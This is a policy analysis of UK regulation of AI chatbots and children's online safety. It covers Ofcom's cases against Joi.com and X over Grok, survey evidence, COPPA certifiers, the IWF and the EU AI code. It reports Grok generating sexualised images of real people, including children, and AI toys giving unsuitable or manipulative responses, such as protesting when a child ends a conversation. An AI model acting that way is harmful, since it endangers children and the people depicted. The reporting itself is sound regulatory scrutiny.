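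Under new section 214A of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, ministers can require a service to keep children out, switch off particular features for them, or limit when and for how long they use it. The power extends beyond illegal content, so it can cover sexual role-play and features that encourage dependence.

Ministers must lay regulations under section 214A before Parliament, and both Houses must approve them. This is quicker than passing a new Act. It also means ministers decide the main restrictions for chatbots, instead of leaving companies to choose measures from an Ofcom code.

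#### What the government plans

More than 116,000 people took part in the consultation and its accompanying polls. About 95% of responses to the survey for parents favoured restrictions on what chatbots can do, as did 74% of young people aged 16 to 21. People who answer a government consultation tend to have strong opinions, so the figures are poor estimates of what parents in general think. Still, ministers had little reason to fear a backlash from those who took part.

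In June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced its first decisions in a progress statement, *Growing up in the online world* (2026). Chatbots whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships would have to exclude under-18s. General-purpose chatbots would stay open to children, but users would have to prove they are adults before using features that enable sexually explicit conversation. This would close the gap for written role-play and resembles the Australian Tier 1 duty.

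DSIT's full response, published under the same title in July, added compulsory breaks for all users under 18 to stop them from spending too long with chatbots or becoming attached to them. An expert panel will advise on how long and how frequent the breaks should be. DSIT also promised action on chatbots that give harmful mental health advice, and did not rule out banning children from some of them.

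Breaks are untested as a way to prevent attachment. Character.AI already notified its younger users after an hour, and DSIT cites no evidence that interruptions work. A child who depends on a chatbot may simply come back ten minutes later. The plan is also hard to reconcile with the promise not to put age checks on general-purpose chatbots, since a provider has to know which users are under 18 before it can interrupt only them. A provider could avoid this by giving everyone breaks, but adults would probably object.

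Even after these changes, the rules might not cover some harmful material. DSIT has committed to making every chatbot act on illegal content, but has made no such commitment for lawful content that is harmful to children. Encouraging suicide is a crime in the UK, whereas praising a teenager for skipping meals usually isn't. A private companion app might therefore have to act on the first but not the second, unless ministers fill the gap through their power over features or their promised action on mental health advice. Some groups asked for a general duty on chatbots to manage risk, which DSIT listed among the ideas it might return to later.

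### What providers have to do in December 2026

The new powers are law, but the chatbot duties that ministers plan to create with them are not.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Illegal content and child safety duties for chatbots that pass the scope test | In force |
| Age checks for services that generate pornographic images, video or audio | In force |
| Stronger codes on child abuse images | Drafts before Parliament since 16 November |
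| Illegal content duties for all other chatbots | Power in place; progress report due by 31 December |
| Under-18 restrictions on sexual chatbots and features | Regulations promised by June 2027 |
| Compulsory breaks for under-18s | Regulations promised by July 2027 |

Winston Taylor does not expect the wider illegal content duties before 2027. The Crime and Policing Act sets a deadline for the progress report but none for the duties. Similarly, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act sets a deadline only for the first regulations, which the government plans to use for its ban on social media for under-16s. Ministers have promised the chatbot rules for children by mid-2027, but the Act does not require them by then.

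For now, a provider has to apply the scope test to each of its features and repeat the test when it adds a new one. If the chatbot is a user-to-user or search service, the provider must assess the risks, protect users from illegal content, protect any children who are likely to use the chatbot, and give users a way to complain. A warning that AI can make mistakes does not satisfy any of these duties.

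A companion app that fails all three parts of the test has no duties under the Act, but its provider still has to obey the criminal law. The Crime and Policing Act creates an offence covering AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material (UK government, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). If a chatbot claims to diagnose or treat a mental health condition, the medicines regulator may also be able to act against it as a medical device. A companion app that a child confides in, but that makes no such claim, would probably fall outside the medical device rules too.

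### Would special rules for chatbots make the Act too complicated?

Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, warned in February that the government could not easily add chatbots to a law written for social media and search engines. It would probably have to write special rules, which would make an already complex Act more complex. Fava would prefer a law that states the results companies must achieve and lets them decide how.

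The government's plans partly support the warning. DSIT intends to exempt chatbots used in business and customer service, and will leave later regulations to define the rest. A company that runs a companion chatbot may soon have to work out whether the chatbot's main purpose is sexual, which of its features enable explicit conversation, and how often to interrupt a teenager. These questions fall under two different powers. Large companies can afford this work more easily than an app company with seven employees.

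But the Act is already complicated for chatbots. A provider can come under it by adding web search or leave it by removing a sharing feature, and its lawyers may struggle to say which replies the duties cover. A single rule for every chatbot open to children would be easier to understand, even if it were added to the existing rules. Fava's objection is a stronger argument against detailed instructions, such as a fixed timetable for breaks, than against extending the Act's basic duties to private conversations.

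A law based on results would also need someone to explain what counts as success. Australia's "appropriate action" has this problem, and the UK's codes were meant to solve it. For chatbots, Ofcom could set a few outcomes that outsiders can test and let each company decide how to achieve them. One outcome could be that an account registered to a 13-year-old cannot obtain a sexual scene. This approach would keep the flexibility Fava wants, provided the safe harbour protected only companies whose chatbots passed the test.

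## Has the Online Safety Act made children safer?

The Online Safety Act has brought age checks to many pornography sites and some social networks, but surveys have not found a drop in how much harmful material children see overall. Changes in how many children come to harm are harder to measure, and nobody has measured them well. The main duties to protect children took effect on 25 July 2025, so the most useful evidence compares the months before and after that date.

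Nearly all of this evidence concerns social media and pornography. It matters for chatbots because the government plans to bring all of them under the same Act and regulator.

### Did services change?

Age checks are the clearest change. Ofcom's *Children’s Online Experiences* (2026) reports that 51% of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile said a service had asked them to prove their age, up from 41%. Among those asked, the share who had faced a check stronger than stating their age rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026. Multiplying these figures suggests that stronger checks had reached about 22% of children with profiles, up from about 10%. The true share may be higher, because some services infer age from behaviour on the site, which children don't notice.

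Pornography sites also made changes. By December 2025, more than half of the 100 leading adult services had added age checks, according to Luck, in *Pornography company fined £1million by Ofcom over failings over age checks*. In July 2026 Ofcom said that age checks had made a significant positive difference, but it had "serious doubts" about some methods that infer age from behaviour. In September it opened a case against the owner of Pornhub, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm's running record of Ofcom's announcements. The site had begun to rely on age signals from Apple, and Ofcom was concerned that the owner had not examined them carefully enough.

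Search tools can still lead people to sites without age checks. When Ofcom searched for pornography through traditional and generative AI search tools, 20.3% of the searches returned links to sites that appeared to have neither age checks nor a block on UK users. For gore, the figure was 29.8%. Ofcom tested the versions that companies offer to software developers, so a child using the ordinary product might get different results.

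Social media companies changed their feeds much less. In May 2026, after Ofcom pressed the largest platforms for improvements, Meta promised to extend some of its controls on sensitive content. But TikTok and YouTube did not commit to significant changes that would reduce the harmful content they serve to children, according to Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online*.

Ofcom has got some companies to change without fining them. Ofcom (2026) announced in January that Snapchat had improved its risk assessment after enforcement action. Snapchat began rolling out measures against grooming in November, according to Ofcom. The file-sharing company Mega redid a risk assessment and began to scan for known child abuse images on one of its services after Ofcom raised concerns in April 2026. Ofcom had offered Mega time to fix the problem before opening a formal investigation, as a regulator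 should at the lowest level of an enforcement pyramid.

Nobody has a good count of how many companies have made changes because of the Act. In an Ofcom survey of 125 services, 44% said they had. Two thirds said they had completed a risk assessment for illegal content, and 41% used a type of age check that Ofcom considers capable of being highly effective. Ofcom warns that the sample is not representative. Companies that ignore the regulator probably also ignore its surveys, so these figures may overstate compliance.

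### How many children get round the checks?

In Ofcom's research, 16% of children said they could get past an age check, and 5% said they had done so. Some may not have wanted to admit it.

A VPN is the obvious way round a UK age check. The BBC story *Porn company starts new age checks after £1m Ofcom fine* reports Ofcom's finding that VPN use more than doubled after the checks began. Much of that increase probably came from adults, who also have to prove their age and may not want to give a pornography site their identity documents.

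A quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN in the previous six months. Some 14% gave a reason from a list that mixed age-restricted content with foreign films and privacy, and another 11% gave no reason, so the answers don't show how many used one to avoid an age check. The checks seem to stop many children who would otherwise come across pornography by accident, but fewer of those determined to find it.

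### Did children see less harmful material?

Ofcom's Children's Online Safety Tracker is the largest official comparison. It covered 1,396 children aged 11 to 17 in spring 2025 and 1,625 in November and December 2025, about four months after the duties began. Researchers showed the children a list of types of harmful content and asked which they had seen in the previous four weeks.

Molly Rose Foundation's *Children’s exposure to suicide, self-harm, and eating disorder content on social media* (2026) also provides an independent comparison, by repeating a survey that the charity ran just before the duties began. M·E·L Research surveyed 1,825 children aged 13 to 17 in 21 schools in April and May 2026. The children answered in class, without their parents watching, and reported what they had seen on six platforms in the previous week.

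| What children reported | Before July 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom: any harmful content | 70% | 73% |
| Ofcom: the most harmful kinds | 30% | 31% |
| Ofcom: bullying | 58% | 62% |
| Ofcom: content that upset, scared or disturbed them | 29% | 24% |
| Molly Rose Foundation: high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders | 37% | 34% |

The "most harmful kinds" of content are pornography and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, which the Act requires services to prevent children from seeing. The figure for this content barely changed. The increase in bullying was statistically significant, but the three-point fall in the charity's survey was not.

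Neither survey suggests that the duties brought a large, quick improvement. Later data from Ofcom's first statutory report on content harmful to children, published in October 2026, showed no significant change in the nine months after the duties began. Ofcom called this "concerning".

One reason is probably that the strongest measures, such as age checks on pornography sites, dealt with a small part of what children see. Those checks don't block videos on other sites that encourage children to starve themselves. In Ofcom's later survey, 11% of children had seen pornography in the previous four weeks, while 23% had seen content about eating disorders and 62% had seen bullying.

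Feeds are a bigger source of harmful content. In Ofcom's survey, 35% of those who had seen such content came across it while scrolling through a personal feed, about the same as before. The charity's figure was around 60%, though its question covered a narrower range of subjects. TikTok was prominent in both surveys. Among children who had seen the most harmful kinds of content, the share who named TikTok as a source rose from 35% to 42%, while the share who named YouTube fell from 32% to 25% and the share who named Facebook fell from 30% to 23%.

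Those shifts are hard to interpret because children may have spent more time on TikTok and less on Facebook. But popularity can't fully explain where children see harm. Only 14% of children used X, yet 61% of those who did had seen harmful content there, about the same share as among TikTok's much larger group of child users.

Counting how many children saw harmful content also doesn't show how much of it they saw. The charity found that 5% of children had seen content encouraging suicide in the previous week, and that 22% of those children had seen it at least ten times on one platform. A child who saw it there twice instead of ten times would still count as exposed. Ofcom's tracker has the same weakness, so both sets of figures may hide some improvement.

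There is no comparison group either. Exposure might have risen without the Act, in which case holding it steady would be a modest success. The surveys can't rule this out, but they give little reason to believe it.

The Children's Commissioner gathered evidence on pornography in the last weeks before the duties began and called it "a snapshot of what rock bottom looks like". The study cannot show on its own whether the Act worked, but it will be useful for comparison if someone repeats it.

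### Were fewer children harmed?

The share of children who had seen something that left them upset, scared or uncomfortable fell from 29% to 24% in Ofcom's tracker. This is the closest thing to a measure of harm, and with samples of this size the fall is probably not due to chance. Ofcom suggests that the most extreme content may have become rarer, but it also warns that children may not accurately remember what they saw or how they felt.

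In the same survey, however, the share of children who were always or mostly happy that what they saw was appropriate for their age fell from 81% to 74%. Fewer children may have seen something shocking while more saw things they thought unsuitable. Children may also have become harder to upset, which would not be an improvement.

Neither question measures lasting harm. No published study appears to have compared rates of self-harm, eating disorders or sexual exploitation before and after the duties came into force and isolated the Act's effect. The charity found that 57% of children with low wellbeing had seen high-risk content in the previous week, against 15% of those with high wellbeing. This could be because the content makes children unhappy, because unhappy children look at more of it and their feeds then show them more, or probably both.

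Trend data on harm from contact with strangers is even more limited. Ofcom's research on 4,097 children aged 11 to 17, published in September 2026, found that 14% had received a request for nude or semi-nude images. There is no comparable earlier figure, so this one serves as a baseline for judging the new anti-grooming measures.

Chatbots are mostly missing from these measurements. Ofcom's before-and-after report covers only services where users can encounter one another's content, so it would exclude a private companion app. The report does state that 11% of children who had used AI had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend", but not whether this helped or hurt them.

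### The fines that nobody collects

Ofcom's main penalty is a fine, and most of the companies it has fined have not paid. Oliver Griffiths, who runs online safety at Ofcom, told the House of Lords committee examining the Act in a letter of 6 October 2026 that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million (*Online Safety Act*, 2026). Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount imposed.

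Griffiths does not name either company, but Reed Smith identifies one of the two as First Time Videos, a pornography company that paid £80,000. The other was probably Itai Tech, the operator of an AI "nudification" site, because the remaining £55,000 matches the amount that the National Law Review lists for it.

Griffiths attributes the poor record to the companies Ofcom went after first, which were mostly small, high-risk services based overseas. If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send in bailiffs. If it has none, Ofcom may have to find the people behind it in another country and persuade a court there to recognise a British judgment. Some companies have deliberately registered in places that require little information about their owners.

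In December 2025, for example, Ofcom fined AVS Group, which runs 18 pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks and another £50,000 for ignoring a request for information. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom fines adult website provider* (2025) reports that the company behind the sites used an address in Belize shared by many firms that have no offices there. The BBC wondered whether AVS knew about the fine. In a separate case, the message board 4chan said it would not comply because it is an American service and British law doesn't apply to it.

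### When Ofcom can ask a court to block a site

If Ofcom cannot collect a fine, it can still threaten business disruption measures, such as blocking access to the service. But it can ask a court for these measures only while the company is still breaching its duties. If the company starts to check ages or blocks UK users, the breach ends and Ofcom can no longer seek an order, even if the fine remains unpaid.

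Griffiths told the committee that Ofcom would like to be able to seek an order for non-payment alone, and to seek one in advance against a site that has withdrawn from the UK but could easily return. It also wants to be able to act on reasonable suspicion in urgent cases. At present, an interim order requires almost as much evidence as a full one. Finally, it wants Parliament to make clear that one order can cover copies of a blocked site that appear at new addresses.

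Blocking a pornography site over an unpaid fine for past failures to check ages would deny adults access even if the site now checks ages properly. Cutting off the site's British income until it pays would be a more proportionate use of the power.

Under the existing threshold, a service can also avoid a court order while some people in the UK can still reach it. An online suicide forum blocked UK users, but Ofcom found that the block was ineffective or not consistently maintained, and continued its case. The forum introduced a further block after Ofcom's final decision. In July 2026, Ofcom concluded that the vast majority of UK users could no longer access the forum, though people with VPNs and a very small number of existing members still could. It decided not to ask a court for an order and described the result as the most it could achieve under the Act.

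### Sites that changed without paying

Unpaid fines would matter less if the sites became safer anyway, and several did.

| Provider | Fines | What happened to the service |
|---|---|---|
| AVS Group | £1.05 million | Added age checks on all 18 sites |
| Xgroovy | £730,000 | Added age checks, then blocked UK users |
| Youngtek Solutions | £600,000 | Added age checks on every site investigated |
| First Time Videos | £80,000 | Blocked UK users |
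| Itai Tech | £55,000 | Blocked UK users before the fine |

The details come from Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance*, Ofcom (2026) on Xgroovy, Digital Watch's *UK’s Ofcom fines adult website over missing age checks* on Youngtek, and an Ofcom announcement on Itai Tech. AVS, Xgroovy and Youngtek each owed far more than £135,000, so none could have paid in full by the date of Griffiths's letter.

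The limits on blocking orders may explain why a company would comply with the regulator's rules but not pay its fine. A site that keeps breaking the rules risks losing its British visitors and its payment services, while one that fixes the problem without paying risks only a slow debt claim across borders. AVS also faced daily penalties that would accumulate until it complied or reached a limit. The companies may also have had other reasons.

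The result is good for children, because a site with a working age check is safer whether or not its owner has paid the fine, but it is a poor deterrent. A new site can skip age checks, earn money from British users until Ofcom intervenes, and then comply. Ayres and Braithwaite's warning about fines smaller than the profit from breaking the rule applies even more strongly when the company pays nothing.

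### Joi.com: a companion chatbot adds age checks

On 15 January 2026 Ofcom began investigating Novi Ltd, whose website Joi.com offers AI companions. The service had about 6.5 million monthly users worldwide and between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). It is small compared with ChatGPT but substantial for a companion service.

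Ofcom was concerned that children could reach pornographic content on Novi Ltd's site because its age checks were too weak. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) also covered the company's duty to assess in writing whether children were likely to use the service. Novi then introduced age checks. On 31 July Ofcom closed the case, saying that enforcement was no longer a priority, and made no finding on whether Novi had broken the law.

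Ofcom took six and a half months to get age checks on Joi.com, a companion chatbot, without issuing a fine. That is a better result than any Australia's regulator has publicly achieved against a named companion service through its codes. But the checks only control who can get in. Ofcom did not examine how Joi.com's characters treat lonely or distressed users, and the checks do not change that treatment for the adults who remain.

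Closing the case without a finding also left open whether a user-made character's replies count as user-generated content. Ofcom had relied on a duty for user-to-user services and took the view that such replies do count. In *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, the law lecturer Rei-Anderson (2026) doubts this, because other users would not normally encounter a reply in a private chat. A contested decision might have settled the question, but the next companion company can still dispute Ofcom's view.

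### Grok: one model, two sets of rules

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers its Grok chatbot as a separate app and through an account on the social network X, where users can ask it to edit pictures. In early January 2026, people were using that account to create and share sexual images of real people, including children. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images from the internet, said that Grok had produced sexualised images of adults and children without their consent, as PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports.

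Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. xAI's early changes left the feature available to paying users, which Technology Secretary Liz Kendall called "an insult", according to NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. By 15 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but kept the investigation open.

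Changes came quickly while public attention was intense and several authorities were asking questions. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. Ofcom's inquiry probably added to the pressure, but nobody can say how much it contributed to the changes.

Ofcom (2026) said on 3 February that, because X is a social network, it could investigate whether X had assessed the risk of these images spreading, taken them down quickly and kept pornography away from children. It could also consider whether xAI needed age checks on the separate Grok app if that app published pornography. But it could not investigate the app for creating illegal images. Ofcom's power over an identical image made by the same model would therefore depend on whether the image reached other users.

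The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened a separate investigation that did cover how xAI developed and ran Grok. Rei-Anderson sees privacy law as a useful alternative to stretching the Online Safety Act. Privacy law would be better suited to images of identifiable people than to a companion app that fosters dependence.

Like eSafety with Roblox, Ofcom decided to do its own testing. It planned to audit X and Grok on X in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026).

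In its update of 14 October, Ofcom said it had found a fault in X's protections for children. Under certain conditions, users who had not proved their age could still see pornography. The fault was not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed it at once, and Ofcom stopped investigating whether X had breached its children's safety duties, without reaching a decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) now focuses on illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

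Nine months after opening its case against X, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision. It said it aimed to give another update before the end of the year. Ofcom has to let a company answer the evidence against it, and a rushed decision against one of Musk's companies would invite a court challenge. Ofcom can punish a failure like this after months of work, but the images spread within days, and it had no power of its own to stop X in the first week.

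### What the critics and Ofcom make of it

The Molly Rose Foundation blames Ofcom for the lack of progress. The charity is named after Molly Russell, who died more than eight years ago after social media showed her large amounts of suicide and self-harm content. The foundation says "disturbingly little has changed" and calls for restrictions on personalised feeds unless platforms meet strict safety conditions. It opposes a ban on social media for under-16s, which it expects to fail quickly.

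The charity's survey and Ofcom's tracker both support the charity's description of what children see, but they don't prove its explanation. Exposure could be flat because Ofcom's codes require too little, because platforms aren't following them, or because changes take longer than a year to have an effect. TikTok and YouTube have refused to promise significant changes to their feeds, which makes the last explanation less likely.

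The numbers also fit Lorna Woods's complaint to the Lords committee that Ofcom's codes concentrate on takedown and age verification. Age checks have spread, but children's exposure to harmful content through feeds has hardly changed.

Platforms may not even have become better at removing the harmful content that children report. Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of Reporting Harmful Content Among 11-17-Year-Olds*, which uses Ofcom's tracker, finds that platforms became about twice as likely to tell children they would look into a report, but that content removal declined. The trend is uncertain because only 12% of the children who had seen harmful content reported it, or roughly 140 children in the later survey. It is still a reason not to treat replies to reports as evidence that children are safer.

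Ofcom is more hopeful. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, said in May that pressure on platforms had brought "some significant safety improvements – particularly against grooming" (STV News, *Some big tech ‘still failing to take action on children’s safety’*), but that more change was needed. The claim about grooming is plausible, but Snapchat only began introducing its measures in November 2026, after all of these surveys. The effect on children has not been measured.

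Ministers have wanted Ofcom to move faster. When Ofcom opened its investigation into X, Kendall said that victims "will not accept any delay", according to City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X*. Ofcom has done badly by that standard. But the government had also left it with a law that did not cover the separate Grok app, so a faster investigation would still have missed part of the problem.

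Musk's accusation that the UK wants to suppress free speech is a weak objection to action over sexual images of real people, many of which may have been illegal whatever Ofcom did. The large fines in the table above concern age checks on pornography and unanswered requests for information, not political opinions. However, when Xgroovy and First Time Videos blocked the UK, adults as well as children lost access to lawful material.

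Rei-Anderson raises a more serious worry about chatbots, that the Act's illegal content duties could compromise users' privacy if they required companies to monitor individual conversations. Rei-Anderson also thinks Ofcom has concentrated on "low-hanging fruit", such as pornography sites with poor age checks and suicide forums. The fines mostly support this, although Ofcom had already opened the X case and has since opened one against Pornhub's owner.

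Griffiths expects larger companies to pay their fines because they have more to lose and usually have assets in the UK. He is probably right, but they may not change a profitable feed or a popular chatbot as readily as a small pornography site adds an age check. Ofcom has not yet fined any of the largest platforms under the Act, so its powers are untested on the services where most children spend their time.

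## How have other industry-run schemes for children and for AI performed?

Australia's chatbot codes and the UK's child safety duties have each been in effect for less than 18 months, but two older schemes have longer records. Private organisations in the United States have certified children's websites under a privacy law since 2000, and a British hotline has been getting child abuse images taken down since 1996. The EU's code of practice for AI models is much newer, but it applies to companies that build the models behind many chatbots.

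### Private certifiers under US privacy law

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 US law, covers websites and apps aimed at children under 13, and others that knowingly collect their data. These services must tell parents what personal information they collect and get a parent's consent before collecting it. COPPA governs data, so it does little to regulate how a chatbot talks to a child.

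A company can comply with COPPA on its own or join a "safe harbour" programme. The organisation running the programme writes guidelines at least as protective as the federal rule, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection regulator, approves them. The organisation then assesses each member at least once a year and disciplines those that fall short. A certified member counts as complying with COPPA. When the FTC approved one programme, it explained that this private discipline replaces a formal investigation in most circumstances.

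*Foghorn Whistle Blows*, published by BBB National Programs, which runs one of the programmes, calls this a "co-regulatory model". It gives industry a larger role than Australia's model does, because industry does most of the checking as well as the drafting.

The members also pay the organisation that checks them. Another certifier, kidSAFE, tells companies on its web page *FTC Approved COPPA Safe Harbor* that certification "helps shield them from the threat of FTC fines and enforcement". A certifier that often refused products could lose business to a more lenient one.

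#### Aristotle and TRUSTe

In 2021 the FTC warned the certifier Aristotle International that it might not be monitoring its members properly. The FTC found the reply inadequate, and its staff said they would recommend revoking Aristotle's approval. Aristotle withdrew on 1 June, before the Commission decided. It was the first of the seven programmes to lose its place on the FTC's list in two decades. Samuel Levine, then acting head of consumer protection, said there was "a clear conflict of interest" when companies fund the organisations that are supposed to police them.

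The history of TRUSTe, another of the seven certifiers, suggests that the FTC removed only one in 20 years because it was slow to act, rather than because the others were doing a good job. In 2017 New York's attorney general alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan the children's pages of "most or all" of its 32 customers' websites for tracking software, according to the law firm Hunton. IAPP's *New York AG settles with TRUSTe over COPPA safe harbor program* reports that the attorney general had already found illegal tracking on the websites of two former TRUSTe clients, Roblox and Hasbro. TRUSTe paid $100,000 to settle.

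TRUSTe had earlier paid $200,000 to settle FTC allegations that it skipped about 1,000 annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications*. It did not lose its approval over either case.

#### Do certified apps behave better?

A researcher whose group tested 5,855 children's Android apps told the Senate Commerce Committee that more than half appeared to violate COPPA. Of the 237 certified apps the group looked at separately, 24 (10.1%) sent out location or contact details without a parent's consent, compared with 4.8% of the full set.

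TRUSTe accounts for much of that gap, with ten of its 24 apps doing this. Without TRUSTe, the certified share is 14 of 213, or 6.6%, and the remaining difference could easily be chance. Only one of the apps came from Aristotle's programme, so the tests provide almost no evidence about the certifier the FTC removed. Some of the data sharing may also have been legal under COPPA's exemptions. Still, certified apps did no better than the rest, as they should have if certification worked well.

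Children's apps did improve later. In *The Effect of Platform Policies on App Privacy Compliance*, Alomar, Reardon and colleagues tested 7,377 of them in 2023 and compared the results with the earlier tests. The share that sent out Android's advertising ID, which advertisers use to track people, had fallen from 59% to 8.8%, and the share that collected a child's location from 3% to 0.1%.

In between, Google had barred children's apps on its store from collecting either kind of data and restricted them to approved advertising software. Alomar and colleagues give these rules much of the credit, although the FTC had also brought cases against app companies. A store would plausibly have more influence than a certifier, because a developer can leave a certification programme and keep selling its app, but few Android developers can do without Google Play.

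#### The 2025 rule

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) tightened the agency's oversight of certifiers. Each programme must now publish a list of the products it has certified. It must also tell the FTC which companies have left, pass on complaints about violations, and report every three years on the technology it uses to check members. The annual assessments must cover security as well as privacy.

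The FTC declined to make certifiers publish their assessments. It said these might contain confidential information, and that publicity could discourage certifiers from identifying problems. The second reason is fair, since a frank private report may do more good than a bland public one. But if the reports stay private, only the FTC can judge whether they are frank. A programme also doesn't have to report a problem to the FTC if the member fixed it promptly and was not disciplined.

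The FTC also decided against new rules on conflicts of interest because it expected the fuller reports to be enough, so the companies still pay their own inspectors.

#### A certified AI toy

The Miko 3 is a talking robot for children aged 5 to 10, and its maker says it has kidSAFE's COPPA certification. In February 2026, staff for two US senators recorded the data passing between a Miko 3 and the company's servers. They found that anyone could download thousands of the toy's spoken replies to children, according to a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026). The replies often included names, and the company took them down after receiving the letter (Senator Blumenthal's office's *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*). The senators asked what testing kidSAFE had done before certifying the toy.

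kidSAFE had told the FTC during the rulemaking that a comprehensive review of members' security was beyond the programmes' competence and would push up their fees. The FTC required it anyway, but the deadline was 22 April 2026, more than two months after the senators' letter. The new rule may make such a gap harder to miss, if the certifiers acquire the skills that kidSAFE said they lacked.

The certificate also covers little of what a toy might say. kidSAFE's *About our seals* requires age-appropriate content, but most of its other requirements concern privacy, parental consent and complaints. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, tested the Miko 3 and two other AI toys. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk of AI toys "unacceptable". Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that 27% of responses in those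 tests were unsuitable for children.

Researchers at the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund have since found Miko's toy less likely to protest when they ended a conversation, according to Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*. Amazon still removed toys by Miko and several other brands from its website after more than 150 organisations and experts asked it to. Miko defended itself by citing its COPPA certification and its own safety benchmarks. As with Google's rules for apps, the store had more power over the product than the certifier did.

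### The Internet Watch Foundation

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is the usual example of an industry scheme that worked. In 1996 the Metropolitan Police told British internet providers that discussion groups on their servers contained indecent images of children, and that hosting them might be a crime. Com Laude's *Internet Watch Foundation Releases 2018 Annual Report* describes the talks that followed between the police, government and providers. The industry then set up the IWF as an independent hotline, partly to protect itself from prosecution.

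People report suspected images to the hotline, and its analysts judge them against criminal law. If a British company is hosting an illegal image, the IWF works with the police to send the company a takedown notice. The IWF cannot fine anyone, but a company that ignores a notice can no longer claim it didn't know about the image if the police follow up. The state has a larger part in this model than the IWF's term for it, "industry self-regulation", suggests, since Parliament decides what is illegal and the courts can punish those who host it.

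| Year | UK share of the child abuse material known to the IWF |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 18% |
| 2018 | 0.04% |
| 2023 | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 0.34% |

IWF's *UK hosted child sexual abuse imagery* counts 987 reports of child sexual abuse material on UK servers in 2024, up from 287, but attributes most of the increase to a single website. The material was offline within 24 hours of the analysts' assessment.

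The UK's falling share is weaker evidence that the hotline works than it seems, because the share would also fall if hosting grew abroad and stayed the same in Britain. The web had only about 80 million users in 1996, so some of the fall must have come from growth in hosting abroad. The small number of British cases and the speed of removal are better evidence.

#### Why it worked

Child sexual abuse imagery is illegal whoever is looking at it, so an analyst can usually decide from the image alone. Anyone can check later whether the page is still up. There were also few hosts to deal with, as offenders used the services of only 29 companies in the UK in 2023, according to an earlier edition of IWF's *UK hosted child sexual abuse imagery*. These companies had little to gain and much to lose by keeping the images.

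Since 2004 the IWF has also given companies a list of web addresses, which they can use to block pages hosted abroad. It shares a second list, made up of hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let software recognise copies of known images. It added 317,101 images and videos to the hash list in 2025, according to its *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*. One analyst's decision can therefore remove copies from many services, including small ones that could not afford their own analysts.

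The IWF's hotline cleaned up British hosting but did not solve the problem abroad. In *Fight against online child sexual abuse content being won* (2018), the IWF acknowledged that the global problem was "as big as ever". In 2025 it acted on 310,437 web addresses, 63% of them hosted in the EU, according to Digital Watch's *IWF data shows 63% of global child abuse content hosted*. A child in an abuse image is no better off if the server is in the Netherlands instead of Britain, so cleaning up British hosting was a real achievement, but a smaller one than reducing abuse.

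#### AI-generated images

UK law treats an AI-generated abuse image as a photograph if it is realistic enough to pass for one. The IWF can therefore put it on the same lists as photographs (IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*). IWF analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI abuse images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before (IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*).

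The AI material shifted heavily towards video. The number of AI videos rose from 13 to 3,443, according to *AI-made child abuse videos see 260-fold increase*, a summary of the IWF's data by The Christian Institute, a campaign group. If the total rose by only 14%, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. The IWF placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 46% of other videos. These figures cover only what analysts found, so they are a poor guide to how much exists.

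Hashes are less useful against this material because they identify copies of images that someone has already found, and an AI tool can produce a new image every few seconds. The IWF, the industry's own hotline, has worked through voluntary cooperation for 30 years, but it now wants governments to force AI companies to make their products safe by design, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels*.

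### The EU code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets out how a company can meet them. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with contributions from about a thousand participants, including AI companies, academics and campaign groups. The companies also had separate workshops with the drafters. The European Commission then approved the code.

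Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act are binding, so a company that refuses to sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta announced that it would not sign. Meta's refusal matters for children because the company offers its assistant inside Instagram and WhatsApp.

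The code has little about children. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models and requires companies to assess four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

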